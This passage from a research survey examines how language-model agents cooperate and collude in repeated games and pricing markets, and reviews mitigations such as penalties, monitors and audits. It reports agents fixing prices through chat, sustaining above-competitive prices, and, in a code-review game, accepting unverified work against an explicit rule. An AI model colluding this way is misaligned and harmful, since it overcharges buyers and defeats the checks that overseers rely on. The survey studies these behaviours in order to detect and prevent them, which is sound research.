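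The improvement required almost entirely invented histories. When half of the 80 rounds were real, no model cooperated more than 32% of the time. In the traveller's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tested invented histories that mixed fully cooperative and fully competitive rounds. How much the competitive rounds reduced cooperation also depended on the model. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after purely cooperative histories but only 3% after mixed ones, while Gemma-3-12B went from 99% to 94%.

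### When one player remembers more

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, these mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs of short-memory agents and more than pairs of long-memory agents. This held for all five models tested.

In the mixed pairs, the agent with the longer memory cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less than its partner. The roles may account for some of this gap, because the agent with the longer memory was always player 2. Liu and colleagues followed the rules of *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which only player 2 can gain by defecting against a cooperative partner in the trust game. Swapping the roles would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

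In the three-player public goods game, the effect of giving agents longer memories differed between models. Cooperation among GPT-OSS-20B agents fell from 47% when all three had short memories to 28% when one had a long memory and 16% when two did. Among Llama-4-Scout-17B agents, it rose from 83% to 89% and then 90%, but fell to 46% when all three had long memories.

### Does reasoning make the decline worse?

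Liu and colleagues argue that long histories reduce cooperation by making agents' reasoning less forward-looking. They counted words in more than 378,000 written explanations. Words about risk and betrayal were about as common with 80 rounds of history as with two, but words about trust and cooperation became rarer, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. Forward-looking words were more common in the immune combinations. This is weak evidence that forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, because the word list includes phrases about maintaining or continuing cooperation, which agents tend to write when they are already cooperating.

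A more direct test was to change how a model reasons. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 explanations from the public goods game that another model had rated as highly forward-looking. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose in all four games:

| Game | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
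| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |

The gains of 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points show that the decline is not inevitable for this model. They don't show that forward-looking reasoning prevents it, because 98% of the explanations that passed the filter for this style ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It did learn more than to repeat a label, since the label for contributing in the public goods game stands for the lowest claim in the traveller's dilemma, where the trained model mostly made the highest claim. Training a second model on cooperative explanations that don't look ahead would help separate the effect of forward-looking reasoning from the effect of cooperative examples. Testing the trained model against a partner that always defects would also show whether it protects itself.

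Finally, Liu and colleagues asked agents for a move without any written reasoning. They highlight the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, for example, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. Picking each model's worst game overstates the typical effect. With 80 rounds, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, made no difference in seven and raised it in four. Averages over all four games give a fairer picture:

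| Models | With reasoning, 2 rounds | With reasoning, 80 rounds | Without reasoning, 2 rounds | Without reasoning, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-OSS models | 71% | 19% | 74% | 25% |
| Other five models | 80% | 62% | 76% | 75% |

Without written reasoning, the average for the five other models barely declined, while the GPT-OSS models declined almost as much as before. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, so they may have kept reasoning despite the instruction not to. If so, these results would support the view that reasoning drives much of the decline.

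Reasoning also affects what agents do with no history. In the prisoner's dilemma without history, every model cooperated at least 87% of the time when it didn't reason, but rates ranged from 3% to 82% when the models did. Deleting the history therefore doesn't reliably make a language model defect.

### Other models and other kinds of memory

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other model set-ups in the same four games, but with much shorter histories. In single rounds, all the recent models defected almost every time. The average payoff rose from 0.07 in single rounds to 0.59 when agents met the same partner repeatedly and saw the last three rounds, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing two or four rounds instead made little difference. Most of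 Liu and colleagues' models also kept cooperating in that game with histories this short, so the two studies agree where they overlap. However, results with at most four rounds of history don't show how the newer models would behave with 80.

Histories were less useful when partners changed every round. Agents that saw their new partner's record scored 0.32 on average, but those that also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners scored 0.23. In the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, shorter records worked better. More information about others reduced cooperation here, even though the histories were short.

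*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reports a much faster decline. In the simulation, 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a plane and played a prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. Each agent could see its last few encounters with each neighbour. In one version, the researchers also gave agents different personalities by assigning scores for traits such as agreeableness.

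| Encounters remembered | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

The high cooperation in the top row does not necessarily contradict *The Memory Curse*, because these agents could still see each neighbour's latest choice. They had roughly the same information as Liu and colleagues' agents had with one round of history, when every model cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The later decline may be so steep because half the agents started out defecting at random, and 3% of later choices were flipped at random. A longer memory therefore included more defections that no agent had chosen. Agents with distrustful personalities apparently made this worse.

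*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that a longer history made Llama2 more cooperative, but only in a way that made it easier to exploit. The model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, Llama2 learned to defect and kept doing so. When the prompt included the full history, Llama2 started to defect but then drifted back, and was cooperating fully after about round 50. The researchers suggest that Llama2 is biased toward cooperation and has trouble using long prompts. The length of the history did not affect how often Llama3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated.

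The format of the history seems to matter less than its content. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, presented the same history of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as a table or as prose, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that result was not statistically significant. Rewriting the description of the agent's character changed cooperation by up to 77.7 points.

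These summaries accompany accurate records, so they don't show what happens when a summary replaces the history. An agent that writes its own notes chooses what to keep. If it recorded only betrayals, the notes could have the same effect as a long history full of defections. A note about a lasting agreement could instead work like Liu and colleagues' invented cooperative rounds.

### Long memory and collusion

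These results don't show that long memories would prevent collusion among pricing agents. Cooperation in these games harms no one outside them, so refusing to cooperate hurts only the players. In a market, sellers who refused to cooperate would benefit buyers. Language models may also treat overcharging customers differently from contributing to a shared pool, because their training includes text about competition law and fairness, but the experiments can't show whether this would make them more or less willing to coordinate.

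Even if the habits carried over, the effect would depend on how the sellers started. Agents that began with a price war would fill their prompts with price cuts, while agents that began at high prices would build up the kind of history that encouraged cooperation in the trust game. Price histories in real markets would also be harder to interpret than a list of moves labelled in advance. Undercutting may also stop early, as it did when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's payoff in the traveller's dilemma settled near 4 instead of falling to 2.

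The agents' owners would also have a reason to fix the problem. Gemma-3-12B's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.59 with two rounds of history to 5.19 with 80. A firm whose profits fell like this could shorten the history, edit it or switch models. A rule limiting agents to one or two past rounds could backfire, because many of Liu and colleagues' agents cooperated most with histories of that length.

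## What makes language-model agents keep prices high?

In *The Memory Curse*, cooperation often collapsed once the prompt listed 80 past rounds. Pricing experiments with language models usually list the last 100 rounds, yet prices stay high.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced the set-up that most later experiments copy. Two models sell in the Calvano market for 300 rounds. In each round, a model's prompt gives its goal, its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The prompt also includes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote in the previous round. The model then writes down its thoughts, replaces both files and sets a price. The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a computer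 program, and the sellers can't exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4, which had found the monopoly price in all three test runs where it was the only seller. They compared two prompts that both asked for maximum long-run profit. The profit prompt also included the line "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt included encouragement to try riskier experiments and a statement that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales.

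With the undercutting prompt, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.689, which is 15% above the competitive price, and the profit gain was about 0.55. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level and some runs above the monopoly price. GPT-4 with the profit prompt also answered "yes" 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the undercutting prompt didn't add new information about demand. Its wording seems to have changed what the model focused on.

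The language-model agents also reached high prices much sooner than Q-learning agents do. At one price change an hour, 300 rounds take less than two weeks, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would have needed more than 45 years.

### Do the agents expect a price war?

The models' plans contain some evidence that they avoid price cuts so as not to provoke retaliation. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one, and most of these came from the profit prompt. But sentences about price wars were only a small fraction of the 88,419 in the plans, so Fish and colleagues also tested whether such sentences affect prices.

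The researchers went back to rounds 2 to 13 of finished runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and asked it for a new price. On average, the model charged 0.039 more than it originally had. When the sentence was about undercutting, it charged 0.038 less. They erased the insights in both cases, so the difference of about 0.077, or 17% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices, came from the content of the plans. This is good evidence that written plans affect prices, although it covers only one price choice at a time, early in a run.

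Actual retaliation was mild. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, agents with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next, and agents with the undercutting prompt charged only 0.002 less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but the response looks too weak to deter price cuts. A one-round cut from 1.78 to 1.60 gains a seller about 0.03, and the response measured with the profit prompt, fading at the measured rate, would cost it only about 0.02. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than these ordinary price changes did, but if it would not, the agents were avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have started.

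### The same prompts with other models

Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Prices averaged 1.79, but the profit gain was about 0.43, lower than GPT-4 achieved with the undercutting prompt. The median price was 1.72, so a few runs probably had very high prices that raised the average but lost customers.

DeepSeek-V3.1 priced more competitively than GPT-4. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both prompts 21 times without changing the rest of the set-up. With the profit prompt, 16 runs ended above the competitive price and only one above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. As with GPT-4, the profit prompt led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but GPT-4 had overcharged even with the undercutting prompt.

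Further training can also change the prices a model sets when the prompt stays the same. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff in simple economic games and another to also consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. With a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price, the moral version charged less, and the original GPT-4o charged slightly more. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, all three charged more than the competitive price. The original came close to the monopoly price, and the moral version charged the least.

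### When the sellers are not alike

Real competitors are unlikely to run identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much differences between agents matter in the Calvano market, using an open DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt listed up to 100 past rounds and the agent's previous pricing plan. It also stated a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and zero for impatient ones. Each set-up had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

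| Sellers | Final price | Above the competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Two patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
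| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 23% | 0.42 |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 15% | 0.26 |

In the five-seller and Q-learner set-ups, prices never settled, so the table shows the lowest price in round 1,000.

The percentages for three to five sellers differ from the paper's 36%, 11% and 3% because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The demand formula gives a competitive price of 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. They conclude that collusion fails with five sellers, but buyers still paid at least 15% more than the competitive price.

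With three sellers, the price of 2.00 is exactly what a cartel would choose. That may be partly luck, since a language model might pick 2.00 because it is a round number. Fish and colleagues guarded against this by multiplying all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs.

Patience had a large effect here, but the effect depends on how the prompt expresses patience. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices barely changed, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often. A discount factor of zero is a much stronger instruction, because it gives future profit no weight.

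Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of unequal data with a version of grim trigger in which a seller may miss its rival's price cut. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ, a seller keeps the high price when its discount factor is at least

(T − R) / [(T − R) + ρ(R − P)].

Given the profits in den Boer and colleagues' two-price game, a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep the high price even if its rival detected only 2% of cuts. The theory correctly predicts that prices would fall, but it doesn't explain why they fell so far. The agents' written reasons suggest a simpler cause. In one run, the seller without data stayed at 1.60, and its rival tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55.

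The low prices against Q-learners may not be due to the mixture of algorithms either. Keppo and colleagues trained each Q-learner with another Q-learner before pairing it with a language model, so it faced an unfamiliar partner. In the rematch tests, Q-learners also charged much less when paired with unfamiliar Q-learners.

A rival that uses a different algorithm can even help a language model raise prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired a language model with a rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step otherwise. The model matched the rule's price from round 3, so the two split the customers, and the rule kept making sales and raising its price. Both reached the highest available price in round 21. This was a single run, but it shows that different algorithms don't guarantee competition.

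Keppo and colleagues also ran their main comparisons five times with GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.93. At that price, by the demand formula, each would earn only about 7% more than the competitive profit. Pairing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered the price to 2.00, and unequal data lowered it to 2.09. Both prices were still above the monopoly price, but closer to it. Since the monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, making these sellers less alike probably increased their profits.

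### Does a free choice of price matter?

Fish and colleagues' agents can set any price, whereas most Q-learners choose from a short list. Bichler and colleagues started with a similar agent in the Calvano market and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agent was limited to 21 prices, and also when it gave a probability for each of the 21 and its price was drawn at random using those probabilities.

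The information the agents received mattered more. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary each roughly halved the price index, and doing both lowered it further. When agents also gave probabilities instead of a price and revised them only every 50 rounds, the index fell to 0.13. Shortening the history without summarizing it did not lower prices. For these agents, the form of the record seems to matter more than its length, although results varied widely between runs of the same set-up.

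The agents' written explanations also changed. When the agents saw full histories and rivals' prices, at least 96% of their explanations discussed the rival. When they saw summaries instead and rivals' prices were hidden, at most 6% did, and the agents wrote mainly about which prices had been profitable for them.

Hiding rivals' prices did less to lower prices when the two sellers had different set-ups. In a market with identical products and a maximum price of 0.36, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that named prices freely with one that gave probabilities. When both agents could see their rival's price, buyers paid an average of 0.356 over the last 100 rounds. When only the agent that named prices freely could see its rival's price, buyers paid 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. The agent that gave probabilities learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable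 as long as its price stayed below its rival's. Each result comes from one run.

The number of sellers also had a less regular effect than in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. Three agents that named prices freely ended at an average of 0.26, but four ended at 0.36. These too were single runs, so they don't show that a fourth seller raises prices.

### Quantities, bids and messages

Sellers can also coordinate through choices other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), language models chose how much of several products to produce, and divided the market between themselves.

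Two firms can earn more by dividing products between them than by competing in both. Suppose each firm can make two products at no cost, and each product's price is 100 minus the total amount of it that the firms make. If the firms compete in both, each makes 33.3 units of each product, both prices are 33.3, and each firm earns about 2,220. If each firm instead makes 50 units of a different product and none of the other, both prices rise to 50 and each firm earns 2,500. A regulator that looked only for two sellers matching each other's prices would miss this, because each product has just one seller.

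Fish and colleagues also ran a first-price auction in which GPT-4 was told after every round what bid would have been enough to win. Similar feedback made Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners bid competitively, but for GPT-4 the result depended on the prompt. Bidders earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

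If language models can send messages, they can make explicit agreements. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes sellers in a simulated auction with an optional chat. Their only stated goal was to maximise profit, but models from every major developer used the chat to form cartels. One seller proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next cycle and that nobody undercut. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, found that two sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. Communication reinforced this behaviour, and the agents imitated human concerns about collusion. The results differed between English and Portuguese.

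A shared chat doesn't always raise prices. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran five sessions of a double auction, a market where both buyers and sellers post prices. Five sellers could chat, and a simulated chief executive pressed them for higher margins. The competitive price was 90, but only one session was trading above 92 after 20 rounds. All five sellers asked for the same price in every round, even after Cahyono erased their memories and the chat. The matching prices were not evidence of a cartel, because the sellers could still copy the price from the public record of trades, and none could gain by undercutting when each had only one unit to sell per round.

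### What survives when the incentive or partner changes?

Cahyono's main experiment tests whether agents keep coordinating after the reason to do so is gone. Two agents check code instead of setting prices. Each tests a short program, then accepts or rejects the other's work. A rule forbids accepting without the other's complete test log, which is always too long to fit in their messages. Agents earn points when their verdicts match the true quality of the work, so accepting usually earns points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept anyway, which harms whoever relies on the checks.

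He saved the history of each pair after its second collusive episode, then continued the same history under different conditions. This makes the comparison unusually clean, because every condition starts from identical records. He used 15 histories for each of three models, and the table shows how often both agents accepted in the following episodes:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
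|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| The same, with past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| The same, with all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion clearly depended on the written record, since erasing all of it ended collusion in every history. Deleting only part of the record often didn't end it, and the part that mattered differed between models. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only the last five episodes gradually stopped colluding once those five no longer included the rewarded episodes. Pairs with the full history still colluded in 72% of episodes six to ten rounds after the rewards had stopped.

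The two agents behaved differently despite the zeros in the bottom row. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. When rewards continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Pairs of new agents colluded that quickly in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively.

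A language model's record can contain a reason that applies to any partner, such as the belief that a summary is good enough evidence, while a Q-learner's table is fitted to one partner. This kind of persistence is also easier in Cahyono's game than in a market. An agent in the game earns points for its own correct verdict whatever its partner decides, so it loses nothing by accepting alone, whereas a seller that keeps its price high alone loses customers.

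Cahyono also tested partner replacement in the Calvano market, using five pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers and Fish and colleagues' profit prompt. Three pairs settled into a band from halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices to 20% above the monopoly price. The other two stayed above the monopoly price. When he continued the three markets with the same sellers, both prices stayed in the band in all 30 rounds. Both were in the band in only 9 of 30 rounds after he replaced one seller, and in 1 of 30 after he replaced both. But the new sellers started near the highest price the prompt mentioned, so replacement broke up the coordination by raising prices. This suggests that some of the high prices came from how the model starts, before it has any history to coordinate on.

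### Which choices did researchers vary separately?

The best evidence on individual design choices comes from tests that changed one thing and kept the model, market and remaining instructions the same.

| Choice | Test | Anything else that changed | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the goal | Fish and colleagues | No | Higher with the profit prompt |
| Content of the plans | Fish and colleagues | Insights erased in both versions | 0.077 between opposite plans |
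| Free choice or 21 prices | Bichler and colleagues | No | No fall |
| Rival's price hidden | Bichler and colleagues | No | Index roughly halved |
| Summary instead of full history | Bichler and colleagues | No | Index roughly halved |
| Shorter history | Bichler and colleagues | No | No fall |
| One seller loses access to rival prices | Keppo and colleagues | No | 1.80 to 1.58 |
| More sellers | Keppo and colleagues | Competitive price also falls | Up with three, down with four or five |
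| Q-learner as rival | Keppo and colleagues | Rival had trained with another partner | 1.80 to between 1.51 and 1.58 |

The effects of other design choices are harder to separate. Lin and colleagues' experiment differs from ordinary pricing experiments in both what agents choose and how many products they sell. Cahyono's double auction combined chat with pressure for higher margins and a public record of trades. Fish and colleagues erased both of the model's files only in a market with one seller. There, 6 of 12 runs found the monopoly price without the files, compared with all 12 when the files remained. This shows that the files help a model learn about demand, but it doesn't show whether two sellers need them to keep prices high.

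Few pricing tests have used the newest models. Bichler and colleagues ran three markets with GPT-5.6 Terra in which agents could see their rival's price. Without reasoning, both sellers charged the highest available price of 0.36 almost all the time. With medium reasoning, buyers paid an average of 0.34 in one market and 0.29 in another. Prices were well above the competitive level in these three markets and in Cahyono's five with GPT-6-Luna.

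## Which design limits have reduced coordination in tests?

Averaged rival prices, staggered timing and counterfactual updating lowered prices in experiments designed mainly to study how coordination arises. Researchers have also designed interventions to prevent coordination by changing what agents learn from, the penalties for overcharging, the learning rules agents use or which sellers buyers can see.

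### Penalising retaliation during learning

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a method called CURB. It lowers a Q-learner's reward if its prices depend on whether its rival has undercut. It works as follows:

1. The agent sets a price in the usual way, and the program adds all sellers' prices to a record of the last 500 rounds.
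2. The program splits the rival's recorded prices into low and high ones at their median.
3. It compares the prices the agent charged just after a low rival price with those it charged just after a high one. The difference is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (the same mix of prices) to 1 (no overlap).
4. If the agent tends to charge less after a low rival price, the program subtracts λ times this distance from its profit before updating its table.
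5. Every 100 rounds, the program also gives the agent five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

Suppose an agent charges 1.80 in 90% of rounds after a high rival price, but in only 20% of rounds after a low one, and charges 1.50 the rest of the time. The distance is 0.7, so if λ is 0.2, the agent's reward falls by 0.14 in every round, on a scale where the monopoly profit is 1. Moving from the monopoly price to the competitive price would cost it 0.34 on the same scale.

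Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in the Calvano market with 20 runs per setting. With λ at 0.2, the average profit gain fell from 0.88 to 0.003. Prices fell by about 19%, from 1.82 to 1.47, and the sellers lost about 31% of their profit. A λ of 0.05 had almost no effect, and with three sellers, λ had to be 0.5. CURB also worked when sellers chose quantities, and it substantially reduced collusion among neural-network agents.

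Both parts of the method were necessary. The penalty alone lowered profits only partway, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. Agents that don't retaliate can still settle on high prices, as stateless agents do. The invented experiences help because the agent learns from them what undercutting would earn, which makes them a limited form of counterfactual updating. The designer has to know the demand formula to write them.

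The theory behind CURB is less convincing than the experiments. Sivachandran and Paleja present a theorem that a large enough λ rules out any stable pair of strategies that relies on punishment, but the argument seems to have a gap. Once strategies have settled, the penalty lowers every entry in the agent's table by the same amount, so it doesn't change which price ranks highest. Because Q-learning compares prices rather than whole strategies, an agent that punishes could go on doing so despite the penalty. The theorem also requires a λ of at least about 1 on this grid, but the largest value tested was 0.5. CURB probably works by disrupting coordination while agents are still learning.

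The penalty also discourages legitimate reactions, because a seller that matches a cheaper rival's discount looks much like one that retaliates. All the agents in these tests used CURB, so the results don't show how a firm using it would fare against one that didn't.

### Warnings and enforced penalties

Language-model agents can be given rules in words, but words alone have worked poorly. Garra added a warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers' prompts that an antitrust regulator was watching and that sustained high prices could bring penalties. In other runs, the program deducted a penalty from the sellers' profits without telling them. Each combination had seven runs, and the competitive price was 1.473:

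| Intervention | Price with profit prompt | Runs above competitive price | Price with undercutting prompt | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | 2 of 7 |

With the profit prompt, the penalty removed most of the overcharge, and the warning removed about half. With the undercutting prompt, prices were higher under either intervention than without one, though still below the competitive level. Seven runs are too few to tell whether that increase is real.

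The penalty follows an economic model of cartel fines, in which damages grow with the size and duration of the overcharge. Each seller has a running total X, updated every round as

new X = 0.9 · old X + 0.15 · (price − 1.473) · sales,

where prices below 1.473 add nothing. The program deducts X multiplied by a detection probability, which rises with the average price over the last 25 rounds and with sudden price increases.

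With Garra's numbers, two sellers at the monopoly price would each earn 33.7 a round before the penalty and 17.4 after it, less than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. But at a steady price of 1.65 they would each keep about 26.9, so moderate overcharging still earns more than competing. The agents ended well below 1.65, so the penalty's size doesn't fully explain their prices. Their written plans showed no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty, which took less than 5% of their profit on average in the last 50 rounds. A real regulator would need good estimates of the competitive and monopoly prices to set such a penalty.

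Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban with enforcement on a larger scale. They used the kind of market in which Lin and colleagues' language models had divided products between them. It has two firms and two products, and each firm can make a different product more cheaply. They did 90 runs per condition across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of which paired a model with itself.

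In one condition, the prompt banned collusion and market division. In another, a monitoring program checked the firms' public outputs, prices and market shares. If it found signs of market division, it moved a firm from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Firms could return to good standing, and each round they received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

Enforcement reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%, and the average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this by arguing that firms are deterred only if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of the sanction is at least as large as the gain from colluding. A ban without sanctions does not meet this condition. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 10 and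 the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the sanction must cost at least 40.

Firms under enforcement also received a new notice every round, so some of the improvement may come from these reminders rather than the sanctions.

A bigger problem is that the score measures how far firms specialise, not what buyers pay. In the original market, where unit costs are 40 and 50, competing firms would sell both products at 63.3 and a cartel would charge 70. Lin and colleagues' agents often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm does this with a different product, the price falls to 57.5, below the competitive level, and the firms earn about as much as they would by competing. The score would still count this as severe collusion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforcement changes how firms divide products, but it doesn't establish that buyers benefit.

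### Learning rules that lead to competition

A designer can also choose a learning rule that doesn't sustain high prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* covers agents that eventually stop using a price if another price would have earned more in nearly every past round.

On the standard 15-price grid, a price of 1.66 earns more in a single round than any higher price, whatever the rival charges, so both agents give up prices above 1.66. With those prices gone, 1.54 earns more than any price above it, and then 1.51 does. At the bottom of the grid, 1.47 always earns more than 1.43. This leaves only 1.47 and 1.51, the two prices closest to the competitive one.

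The theorem for this market requires two sellers with equal costs and equally good products, logit demand, and a price grid that extends above and below the competitive price. If both sellers use a rule from this class, in the long run they will charge prices within two grid steps of the competitive price in nearly every round. That allows prices up to 1.55 on the 15-price grid, or 1.48 with 100 prices over the same range. The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. In simulations of a million rounds, two rules of this kind reached the competitive price.

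An agent can learn separately for each remembered state and still belong to the class, provided it judges each price by the profit it earns that round. Q-learning doesn't belong because it also counts expected future profit, which can make a price cut look bad if it leads to a price war. Asker and colleagues' agents ignored future profit but still overcharged, because they had stopped trying the prices that would have earned more. An agent that considers only the current round's profit also can't plan an introductory discount, which is a drawback for firms.

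Many rules in this class come from research on no-regret learning. An agent has no regret in the usual sense if, over time, it earns at least as much on average as it would have with the best fixed price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* proves that this guarantee does not prevent collusion. For example, a market might have no costs, a competitive price of 2 and customers who always buy from one of two sellers. If both sellers charge 990 in the same 1% of rounds and 10 in the rest, each earns 9.9 a round on average. A fixed price near 8 would earn about 7.1, and one near 983 about 9.8, so neither seller has regret.

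Swap regret, a stricter measure, is the extra profit a seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one, with a different replacement allowed for each price. In the example, a seller that charged 8 whenever it had charged 10 would have earned about 7 in those rounds instead of 5, so its swap regret is large. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) proposes defining competitive pricing as pricing with low swap regret. Any seller can meet this standard, whatever its rivals do.

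The stricter standard matters when sellers use different algorithms. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller leads a standard no-regret learner to charge more than the competitive price for much of the time. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, and neither has regret in the usual sense. Multiplicative weights, one of the rules that reached competitive prices in the simulations above, can be led in this way. A rule that reaches competitive prices against a copy of itself may therefore not do so against a more strategic rival.

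### Auditing prices instead of programs

An auditor can use sales data to test whether a seller's algorithm has low swap regret, without access to the seller's program. In the original audit, which Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed in 2024, a seller submits its price and sales for each round, along with the probability that its algorithm would choose each available price. Because the algorithm sometimes tries other prices at random, the auditor can estimate what each price would have earned. The seller passes if its estimated swap regret is low enough.

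This test would detect both sellers that retaliate and sellers stuck at a high price by mistake, since both could have earned more in the short run. It can therefore be used without settling whether Q-learners really punish price cuts.

However, the audit may need a great deal of data. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result grows in proportion to

(k · p / (a · r))² · log(k/d),

where k is the number of prices, p the highest price, a the lowest probability of trying any price, r the permitted regret per round and d the acceptable chance of error. With 15 prices up to 2, a 1% chance of trying each, a permitted regret of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 500 billion. That is a worst-case figure that leaves out a constant factor, so real audits might need far fewer rounds. But the seller would also have to price at random at least 15% of the time.

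Hartline and colleagues later removed the requirement to try every price. For prices the seller never used, the refined audit uses the result that gives the seller the highest regret while remaining consistent with the data. A seller can then avoid some prices and still pass if this worst-case regret is low.

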